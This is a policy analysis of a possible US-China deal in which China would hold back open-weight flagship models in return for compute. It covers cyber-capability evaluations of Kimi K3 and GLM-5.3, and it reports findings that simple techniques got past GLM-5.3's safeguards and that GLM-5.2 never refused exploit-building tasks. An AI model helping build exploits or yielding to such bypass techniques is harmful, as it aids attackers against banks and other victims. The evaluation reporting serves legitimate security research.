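Alibaba should know better than anyone what open releases earn, and its managers and researchers disagreed about it. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Qwen's technical team wanted to publish all its weights, while management cared more about API revenue. Hui Binyuan, who led Qwen's coding work, left for Meta that month. In early March, Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead and a prominent advocate of openness, resigned on the same day as Yu Bowen, the head of post-training.

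Money was a large part of the argument over Alibaba's open releases. CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) reports that the company was trying to work out how these releases affected its API sales. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* suggests that managers had once judged the Qwen team by downloads and derivative models but now wanted commercial results. On 5 March, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told staff by email that the company would keep its open-source strategy.

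By April, Alibaba's strategy for its best models had clearly changed. The Financial Times' *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* reports that Zhou Jingren, formerly the cloud division's chief technology officer, had taken charge of AI. Cheung and Wang suggest that the dispute may have driven Zhou out of the company, but the Financial Times had seen or heard of a staff memo that supports its version. A person familiar with Alibaba's plans told the newspaper that Lin's focus on benchmarks and open source "doesn't provide value for the cloud business". Alibaba released several closed models that month and kept its leading ones proprietary, though it planned to keep publishing advanced models in some areas. Qwen4-Max, which is closed, fits that policy.

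Most of Alibaba's AI-related cloud revenue came from renting out chips. Selling access to models was a small, low-margin business that managers wanted to grow. Releasing a model openly makes that growth harder, because any competitor with chips can sell access to the same model. ByteDance, which was taking AI business from Alibaba, keeps its main Doubao models closed.

The dispute was only partly about openness. Lin was also under pressure because MiniMax, Z.ai and Moonshot, which all publish weights, had released models that beat Qwen at coding. The case against openness would be stronger if those companies had been losing to closed rivals. Still, Alibaba's decision suggests that a company with plenty of chips and an existing sales force does better by keeping its best model to itself. If China promised to withhold the weights of its flagship models, Alibaba would have to change little and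 would avoid competing with free models from Moonshot and DeepSeek.

### Borrowed chips and Chinese chipmakers

Start-ups are in the opposite position. Once Kimi K3's weights were out, anyone with enough chips could serve the customers whom Moonshot had turned away for lack of capacity. Moonshot could not have collected their fees anyway, and it kept their attention. Chinese companies have less money than American ones to add capacity by building data centres. Cheung and Wang report the US-China commission's finding that the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent under $40 billion.

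Outsiders also improve the models. The Munich company TNG, for example, combined several DeepSeek models into its own version, and OpenRouter's customers processed 1.13 trillion tokens with TNG's models in the year to November 2025. Many volunteers compress models to fit on cheaper hardware. According to Hugging Face, independent developers accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025, largely through work of this kind. When outsiders publish their methods, the original developer can use those methods too. But outsiders can do little about the developer's bigger shortage, which is compute for training its next model.

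Chinese chipmakers benefit as well. Before a chip can run a model efficiently, engineers have to write software that fits the model's calculations to the chip, and they do this best when they have the weights. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format it said was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. When its next major model came out in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on the first day, according to Sharma. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May that Chinese chips were quickly eroding the advantage Nvidia gets from CUDA, its programming software. He also said that four Huawei chips are needed to match one of Nvidia's.

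This benefit is real, but it hardly depends on publishing weights openly. Chipmakers who had the model working on launch day almost certainly received the files, or detailed specifications, beforehand. DeepSeek could keep supplying these to eight companies under contract even if it never published another flagship model. Open release mostly helps afterward, by letting companies that buy Huawei chips download a good model to run on them. A release limited to customers in China would keep much of that advantage, though the weights might leak. It would also still give Chinese ministries and banks the offline copies they want.

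### Does technology carry rules with it?

The benefits abroad are harder to keep under a ban. Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, two Chinese legal scholars, argue that countries receiving open-weight models as a public good will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting rules alone. Cheung and Wang see a similar plan in the World AI Cooperation Organization, which they compare to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, the development bank China set up a decade earlier. The new organisation offers members access to AI models, much as the bank offered them finance.

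Many countries have taken up the offer. Stanford HAI thinks Singapore's decision to build its national model on Qwen may bring Alibaba's cloud customers from across Southeast Asia. In South Africa and other sub-Saharan countries, Huawei sells DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service. Huawei has also opened data centres in Egypt, along with an Arabic language model, and pledged to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. Cheung and Wang say uptake has been quick across Africa and Latin America, but they give no figures, and the evidence for Latin America is especially thin.

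The trouble with Zhang and Xu's argument is that weights come with no obligations. A ministry in Kenya can download Qwen, put it on an American cloud, retrain it on Swahili documents and never deal with a Chinese company again. A model does keep some of its developer's choices, such as restrictions on discussing Tiananmen Square, but Stanford HAI reports that users can remove these fairly easily.

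Meta's Llama is a good test of the theory. Nothing suggests that Chinese labs' early use of Llama made Beijing more willing to accept American rules on AI. Llama's popularity didn't last, either. Its share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, according to Lambert and Brand. Aubakirova and colleagues found that capable new models can win a large share of users within weeks. Chinese models could lose their users just as quickly if a better free model appeared elsewhere.

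Sharma makes a more convincing case for Chinese influence, based on what users need besides the weights. A government may get its model for free and then depend on Huawei's chips, Alibaba's cloud and engineers trained on both. It will also want the next version of the model, which only the developer can supply. Sharma argues that Huawei gained its power over telephone networks in a similar way, by becoming the supplier that customers had to return to.

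For now the dependence is shallow, as Sharma acknowledges. Southeast Asian developers deliberately mix American and Chinese base models. Many African projects run on American clouds. Malaysia announced a national AI system in 2025 that combined DeepSeek's model with Huawei's chips, and withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Chinese models have earned China a lot of goodwill and some customers, but there is little sign so far that anyone has adopted Chinese rules because of them.

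A deal with Washington could still embarrass Beijing. Stanford HAI notes that the Chinese government presents its openness as a contrast to American export controls and closed models. Governments that have built on Qwen or DeepSeek would learn that China was willing to trade away their next upgrade for American chips. That could lose China more goodwill than if Beijing introduced the same restriction on its own and cited safety as the reason.

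### What each kind of restraint would cost

These are rough judgements, from the cheapest promise to the most expensive:

| Restraint | Cost to companies | Cost to the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|
| Remove knowledge of biological weapons | Very small | Almost none |
| Delay flagships by about six months | Substantial for start-ups, small for Alibaba | Moderate, mostly abroad |
| Withhold models with strong hacking skills | Nearly the same as a ban on top models | High abroad, with some gain in security |
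| Withhold all top models permanently | Very high for start-ups, small for Alibaba | High abroad, low at home |

The narrow ban on dangerous capabilities appears in two rows because its cost depends on the capability. Customers do not pay for help with pathogens, and the biology filtering experiments showed no damage to a model's other abilities. Developers would have to pay for the filtering and the tests, but that expense is small compared with the cost of training a flagship model.

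Hacking skill is harder to remove, as Moonshot found with K3.1 Pro, because it comes with the programming skill that many customers pay for. A company that could not separate the two would have to withhold the whole model, so a ban that sounds narrow would soon cover nearly every flagship model.

The harm to developers from delaying an open release grows quickly with the length of the delay. According to Hugging Face, interest in an open model peaks almost as soon as it comes out and lasts about six weeks on average. Moonshot and Z.ai already wait around two weeks before releasing weights, so a deal requiring a one-month delay would hurt them little. A six-month delay would hurt them much more. Moonshot launched K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro in October, so under a six-month rule K3's weights would have come out in January 2027, when the company was already selling a better model.

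Two things would limit the harm to Chinese developers from releasing weights later. First, all of them would be delayed together, so none would lose ground to the others. American open models also seemed to offer limited competition, since the largest had fewer than 130 billion parameters for most of 2026. Second, each developer would be the only seller of its new model until it released the weights. That exclusivity is worth little to a company without the chips to serve more customers, but much more to one that has just received a shipment from Nvidia. If start-ups as well as Alibaba received chips, the chips would compensate the companies that lose most from the delay.

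A permanent ban would still leave start-ups with Li's problem. More chips would let Z.ai serve more people but would not make an American bank trust a Chinese API. Moonshot and DeepSeek would have to rely on customers in China and in countries where buyers care less about where their data goes. They would compete there with Alibaba and ByteDance, which have far larger sales operations.

The state would lose less at home, since it could arrange private copies for ministries, banks and chipmakers. Abroad, it could offer members of the World AI Cooperation Organization smaller open models and cheap API access to the flagship models. But API access would leave those countries dependent on a foreign company's servers, and many of them chose open weights to avoid that dependence.

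## What would the United States gain and lose if China held models back?

The United States would mainly gain time. Open-weight models have been matching the hacking skill of the best closed models after about four to seven months. A Chinese promise to hold models back could lengthen that lag and give banks, hospitals and software makers longer to fix their weaknesses. The promise would not protect them from the Chinese state, which would still have the withheld models. Many American companies would lose a cheap supply of models they can run themselves. The security gain would also shrink as soon as a developer in another country published an equally strong model.

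### Government tests of Chinese models

In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two exercises. One of them, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks, each of which gives the model a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model tries to build the most powerful attack it can from the flaw, and earns credit for milestones ranging from a simple crash to running any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June. K3 never reached the final milestone, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

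The other exercise was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven. The network had a deliberate route in, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the evaluators concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once given a foothold. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The evaluators had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models than the evaluators did.

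GLM-5.3 came out the next month and did much better. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reports that when Japan's AI Safety Institute first ran it on ExploitBench, it averaged 0.61 points out of 16, worse than its predecessor. According to the logs, it had submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings that control how the testing software handles the model's reasoning, and the average rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2 scored 3.37 under the new settings, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.22 in a comparison run. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of attack on eight tasks, Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none.

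The institute got a nearly fourteenfold improvement by fixing its own test, so a low score is weak evidence that a model is safe. A high score may overstate the danger, because all 41 flaws were already public, the model may have seen solutions during training, and V8 ran alone, without the protective layers of a real browser. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in a broader test by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but it still trailed the leading models.

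Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also found, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to stress this, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is consistent with the finding, since the earlier model never refused to continue on ten exploit-building tasks. Better safeguards would not help for long, because anyone with the weights can remove them.

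The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, but it did not test whether the answers were right. According to Huxiu's Chinese translation of a report (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test on which humans averaged 22.6%. Answering exam questions is very different from growing a pathogen, but China would give up so little by promising to filter such knowledge that Washington should probably ask for the promise anyway.

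### How many months behind?

Evaluators measure the gap in months by finding the closed model that performs about as well as the open one and counting the time between their release dates. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does this for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, using 70 short security tasks and several simulated networks. The American agency, CAISI, has made similar comparisons, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers one for V4-Pro.

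| Model | What the evaluators tested | Approximate lag | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | General ability | 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months | UK AISI |

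Chinese models seem closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, and the gap has shrunk. UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It also warned that the new figures could not be used to predict whether open models would match the big jump in hacking skill that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. About four months later, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits.

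More recent estimates differ on where the gap is heading. Tom's Hardware, citing a Mozilla report, put it at four months in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that American export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen it to as much as nine months.

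A six-month delay to Chinese flagship releases would bring the lag back to about ten months, the top of the range that UK AISI measured in 2025. The safety benefit would be useful but modest. Defenders could do a lot with the time. Organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Someone still has to write each fix, and thousands of companies then have to install it.

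### Who attacks with Chinese models?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that attackers were using Chinese models. In the clearest public case, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House Select Committee on China cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

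The case supports Bessent's statement but is weaker evidence about open weights. If the attacker used DeepSeek's API, withholding the weights would not have prevented the attack, though the company could have banned the account. The Japanese institute mentions a more relevant case, in which attackers installed an open-weight model on cloud servers they had hijacked, according to 日本時事新聞.

Those attackers used someone else's compute, which weakens the Z.ai engineer's argument that few people have enough to do much harm with a downloaded model. Others can rent Nvidia's H200 chips by the hour from cloud companies, and two H200s have enough memory for the compressed version of GLM-5.3. A ransomware gang can also afford to use the model at standard API prices. The Japanese institute estimated that GLM-5.3's work on all 41 ExploitBench tasks cost $679, or about $17 per task.

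Weaker models cost even less. UK AISI calculated that one long attempt to attack its simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but V4-Pro got stuck much earlier, and repeating an attack helps only if the model sometimes succeeds. Small models are improving quickly, though. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's hacking test.

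The engineer's argument works better for very large-scale attacks. Searching thousands of networks for unknown flaws would take a lot of chips, and most governments with that many chips already have good models. Holding models back would therefore do the most against criminals and against states such as North Korea, which have skilled hackers but probably cannot build a frontier model themselves.

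Holding models back would do nothing about China's own hackers. CNAS (2026) distinguishes the danger that the Chinese Communist Party will use AI systems directly from the danger that the systems will spread around the world. A promise not to publish weights addresses only the spread. Chinese intelligence agencies could keep using the unpublished models, and a compute concession might give them more chips to run those models on.

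Criminals could also turn to closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude against about thirty organisations. Anthropic noticed and banned the accounts. Pushing attackers towards APIs would give defenders some chance to catch them if the company running the API looked for misuse. A Chinese company might not look very hard for attacks on American targets.

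The United States would also know less about what Chinese models can do, while sending China more chips. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. If Chinese flagship models were closed, the agency would have to test them through the developer's API, and the developer could watch the tests, limit them or swap in a different version. Kimi K3's evaluators ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted at the time.

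### American winners and losers

American companies rely on the Chinese models that worry Washington. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the China committee found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use was hard to track. They sought documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Slashdot reports that Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi. It also names Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, among the executives who publicly recommend Chinese models for cutting costs.

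The savings from using Chinese models can be large. UK AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on security tasks that both models solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. The ratios would be different for other kinds of work, but a start-up that spends most of its money on tokens would notice even the smaller difference.

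Companies could keep running any weights they had already downloaded, so the loss would be small at first and grow as those models aged. Many companies would not trust a Chinese API as a replacement. An API also could not replace the weights in some safety experiments, including some that UK AISI runs.

OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit most obviously, because they would face less competition on price. Both have warned about Chinese open models. Three days after Z.ai presented GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, issued a warning about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic's published view is less one-sided than its commercial interest might suggest. Fasano and colleagues say that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but that its abilities can also help defenders.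 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for tighter chip controls since at least January 2025, so the company would probably welcome Chinese restraint but oppose trading American compute for it.

Nvidia's interests are almost the reverse. It profits when more people run models on their own hardware, which free models encourage. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised Chinese open models as world-class on a visit to Beijing in July 2025, and the company publishes its own open-weight family, Nemotron. But Nvidia also wants to sell chips to China, and a deal that reopened the Chinese market would probably be worth more to it than the business it would lose if a few flagship models stayed closed.

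The two House committees worry more about dependence than about prices. They compare the models to the cheap telephone equipment that rural American carriers bought from Huawei and ZTE. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The committees say that state support lets Chinese developers bear heavy losses, and that these developers have begun to tighten their licence terms for large commercial users. On this view, American companies would benefit from losing the supply early.

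The comparison only partly works, because an app that sends its requests through a service like OpenRouter can switch models in minutes, without anyone replacing equipment on a tower. The committees reply that companies adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products, so that replacing it can take months. That is true of a company like Anysphere, which built a main product on Kimi, but probably not of most customers.

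A less obvious loss would be weaker competition. Williams (2026) argues in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the United States bet on frontier models and could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Chinese restraint would ease that pressure, but it would also remove one of the main reasons for American developers to cut prices or publish strong open models of their own.

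### What Washington could do alone

American companies can legally use Chinese models. Washington could discourage or forbid this without offering Beijing anything, and it has already taken some steps. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on its Entity List, so American companies need a licence to sell it controlled technology. The listing does not stop anyone from downloading the models the company gives away, and Z.ai has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

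Governments can also refuse to use Chinese AI. Texas banned DeepSeek from state-issued devices in January 2025. They can also issue warnings, which reach more people but aren't binding. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory in September 2026, which the House committees drew on. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, according to Huxiu's translation. The first Japanese test of GLM-5.3 suggests that an assessment done that quickly could easily be wrong.

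A general ban would be harder. The Commerce Department can prohibit technology from rival states, and in 2024 it used that power against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. It also drafted a measure on Chinese models but halted it in summer 2026. The power rests on an emergency law that exempts "information or informational materials", and judges blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020 partly because of that exemption. Weights that anyone may copy for free might qualify for the exemption too, although Congress could settle the matter with a new law. A ban would be difficult to enforce in any case, because a downloaded model works without the constant updates that Kaspersky's customers needed and the government could cut off.

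Sanctions over distillation would target the developers. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reports that in July Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese companies that had stolen from American ones. A House bill, H.R. 8283, would punish foreign companies that extract abilities from American models, according to Pixelmind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*. The House Committee on Homeland Security says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest American models' outputs. Chinese experts in Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) call such claims groundless.

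Most of these measures work only on people who obey American law. A criminal gang in another country will ignore a ban, and if Hugging Face took the files down, the gang could get them from ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site. South Korea's banks would have been no safer. American defenders could even be worse off, because they would have to give up a cheap model that attackers could still use. If China held back, the weights would not be released at all, but Washington cannot order that by itself.

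It can, however, slow the companies that make the models. If Chinese developers depend on distillation as heavily as the House committees believe, stopping it would make their releases weaker everywhere, and chip controls have a similar effect. Both are among the reasons for the nine-month lag that Ahmed describes. Washington may therefore get some of the delay it wants without a deal. Giving China more compute would reduce that delay, because Chinese companies would use the chips to build better models. To make up for this, China's promise to hold models back would have to withhold more capability than the chips added.

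### If other countries publish instead

Even a permanent Chinese ban would help only until another open developer caught up. That could take a while, because Mistral's and OpenAI's open models are much smaller than the Chinese flagships and at least a year old. But if someone caught up in three months, the United States would have given up compute for only three months of benefit.

American policy could shorten that time. The House committees that warn about GLM-5.3 also want the country to build an open-weight alternative, and the White House's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish weights. An American model as capable as GLM-5.3 would be just as useful for robbing a Korean bank. Its developer could try to remove the dangerous skills before release, but Moonshot had little success with that. If China held its models back, many customers would also look for a new free model,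 giving Mistral, Nvidia or a newcomer a good reason to supply one.

China could therefore reasonably demand the same promise from the United States. American developers would give up little at first, since they already keep their strongest models closed, and the security gain would last longer if both countries held back. But Washington has no obvious way to enforce such a promise. Its one attempt to control the export of weights, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, would have required licences only for closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and it exempted any of those that were weaker than the best open model. Each strong Chinese release could therefore have reduced the number of models the rule covered. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. A new rule against publication would also face a constitutional challenge, because American courts have treated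 published source code as protected speech. Neither government could bind the French developer Mistral.

Beijing might care more about closed American models than open ones. In September Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to the country's critical infrastructure (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen did not claim that anyone had used them against China. Both models are closed, so an American promise about open weights would not affect them. Chen would presumably prefer access to such models for Chinese defenders, or a promise not to use them to attack Chinese power grids, and Washington would find either much harder to give. China might not even want American developers to stop publishing weights, since many of its own labs started by building on Llama.

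## What compute could the United States offer, and has the trade been raised?

The United States could offer China chipmaking equipment, high-bandwidth memory, newer Nvidia chips, remote access to chips abroad, or more licences for the H200, an older Nvidia chip. The H200 licences would be the easiest to grant but are probably worth the least, because Washington has already approved far more H200s than Beijing has let into the country. American and Chinese officials talked about AI repeatedly in 2026, but neither government has publicly offered to trade compute for restraint on open-weight models. Chip controls were not part of the September talks, and the Commerce Department tightened them in November.

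### How short of compute is China?

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has estimated that China has 5% as much compute as the United States. He has a reason to stress the shortage, since his company wants more chips, but other estimates also show a large gap. By one estimate, American companies have about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies have about 10%, roughly a seventh as much.

In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI compared Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. If both ran equally efficiently, a training run that takes Colossus 2 one month would take Horinger about fourteen. A Chinese developer would train a smaller model rather than wait that long. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer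 chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more power for the same work.

Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. On paper, a 910C does about four-fifths as many calculations per second as an H200. If Huawei met its target, its 2026 output would equal about 480,000 H200s by that measure, or only 150,000 Nvidia chips by Liang's ratio of four Huawei chips to one of Nvidia's. *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that compute is now the deciding factor because Chinese and American models are nearly equal. If that is right, compute is the best thing Washington has to offer, but giving it up would also do the most harm to the American position.

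### Five possible concessions

This ranking starts with the concession that the Chinese state would probably value most:

| Concession | Training models | Serving users | China's chip industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | No help for years, then a lot | No help for years, then a lot | Very large gain |
| High-bandwidth memory | More and better Chinese chips | More and better Chinese chips | Large gain |
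| Newer Nvidia chips | Large and immediate gain | Large and immediate gain | Loses customers |
| Remote access | Large and immediate gain | Useful, mainly for users abroad | Loses some customers |
| More H200 licences | Moderate gain | Moderate gain | Loses some customers |

A start-up such as Moonshot would rank them very differently, because it needs chips for its next model and a better chip factory in 2030 would not help with that.

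The most advanced chip factories use extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print tiny circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. Chinese factories have to print the finest patterns in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Better equipment would raise their output and eventually let them make faster chips, but engineers would need years to install it and get it working well. The United States also could not open up sales of this equipment alone, because the Netherlands and Japan license their own companies' exports.

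High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is made of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. A model reads many gigabytes of weights from memory to produce each token, so slow memory limits how many users a chip can serve. The United States has restricted HBM sales to China since December 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that HBM was the main bottleneck in Huawei's chip production. If so, allowing HBM sales would help Chinese companies much sooner than new lithography machines would, because Huawei could put the memory straight into chips it already knows how to make, but it would also make Huawei a stronger competitor to Nvidia.

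Newer Nvidia chips would help Chinese developers the most in the short run. The B200, from the generation after the H200, does a little more than twice as many calculations per second. Developers could use it with their existing software, whereas moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting some of it. But every Nvidia chip Alibaba or Tencent buys could mean a lost order for Huawei.

With remote access, a Chinese company could rent those same chips in Malaysia, train a model there and download the finished weights. It would not need to get any hardware through Chinese customs. Rented chips are less suitable for a Chinese bank or ministry that wants to keep its data at home. The owner can also cut off access, so remote access is an easier concession to take back than delivered chips.

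### Why more H200 licences may buy little

Washington has already made one large concession without getting any restraint on model releases in return. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse H200 licences for China and began considering applications case by case. By 11 May it had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, according to figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November and PBS News reported in *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Together, those chips have nearly as much raw processing speed as two years of Huawei's planned 910C production.

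The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the car maker BYD. The Pentagon says all four companies have ties to the Chinese military, so even this concession is controversial in Washington.

Very few of the H200s reached China. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far. This included exports to Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. In September Chinese customs was still blocking the chips the United States had licensed, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has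 also said that Chinese companies placed few orders. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

But Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell more than 3.4 million chips. Sellers have little reason to ask for too few, so that figure probably overstates demand, but it is hard to believe there was none. Moonshot was turning away subscribers for lack of compute the month Kessler testified. Chinese companies would probably buy a lot of H200s if their government let them, and the small number of orders reflects Beijing's preferences more than the companies'.

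Beijing has good reasons to favour Chinese suppliers. Huawei needs orders to pay for better chips and developers to write software for them. Washington can also cut off American supply at any time, as it did in 2025 with the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, before reversing the decision. Licences for another 500,000 H200s would therefore be worth little unless Beijing also changed its import policy. Offering them might even embarrass Chinese negotiators, because China would have to restrain Moonshot in return for chips that its own customs officers were blocking.

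Yet Beijing does want looser controls. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) lists them among Xi Jinping's top requests for the September summit. The controls also cover the equipment that China needs to make its own chips, and Beijing may want its companies to be free to buy the best foreign chips for a few years without coming to depend on them. Beijing would therefore probably still want access to equipment, HBM and perhaps a limited number of chips better than the H200.

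Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek would lose the most from holding back their models, but equipment and memory would go to chipmakers. Beijing would have to compensate the start-ups another way, for instance by giving them priority on Huawei's new chips, or order them to comply.

### The November restrictions

Until November, Chinese companies could rent a lot of advanced computing power abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security filed a rule against this on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

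The rule controls hardware, not the rental itself. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent company is. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with.

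An H200 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, or about 330 of the newer B200s. That many chips can serve a fair number of users or fine-tune a model, but they are far too few to train a flagship model in a reasonable time. A provider cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work across several sites, because linked data centres count as one. The rule also covers an owner who buys chips for another purpose and later rents them to a Chinese company.

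Other parts of the rule make it harder to smuggle chips or have them made under a false name. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying American companies. Factories that make chips for outside designers have fewer ways to show that a powerful chip is not meant for a data centre. The remote-access control does not cover HBM sold separately, but earlier restrictions on selling it to China still apply.

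Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". By granting or refusing these licences, Washington could bargain with access to compute that Chinese companies already had. A month earlier, China's draft export catalogue proposed licences for open-weight releases that had previously needed none, which would give Beijing similar leverage. Neither government presented its rule as a bargaining chip.

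The November rule also formally repealed most of the AI diffusion rule, including its classification for model weights. The United States would therefore be asking China to control exports of model weights just after removing them from its own export control list. It can still restrict particular models by order, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June.

The rule's origins give some indication of who would have to agree to a compute concession. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the AI talks with China and has accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of failing to keep Nvidia chips from China.

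A scandal at Nvidia has also made a concession harder. PBS News reports that Jensen Huang stepped down as chief executive amid allegations of an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Chinese firms use for remote access. China's foreign ministry has rejected accusations that the Megaspeed executive was a spy. Whether or not the allegations are true, few American politicians would want to propose more remote access now.

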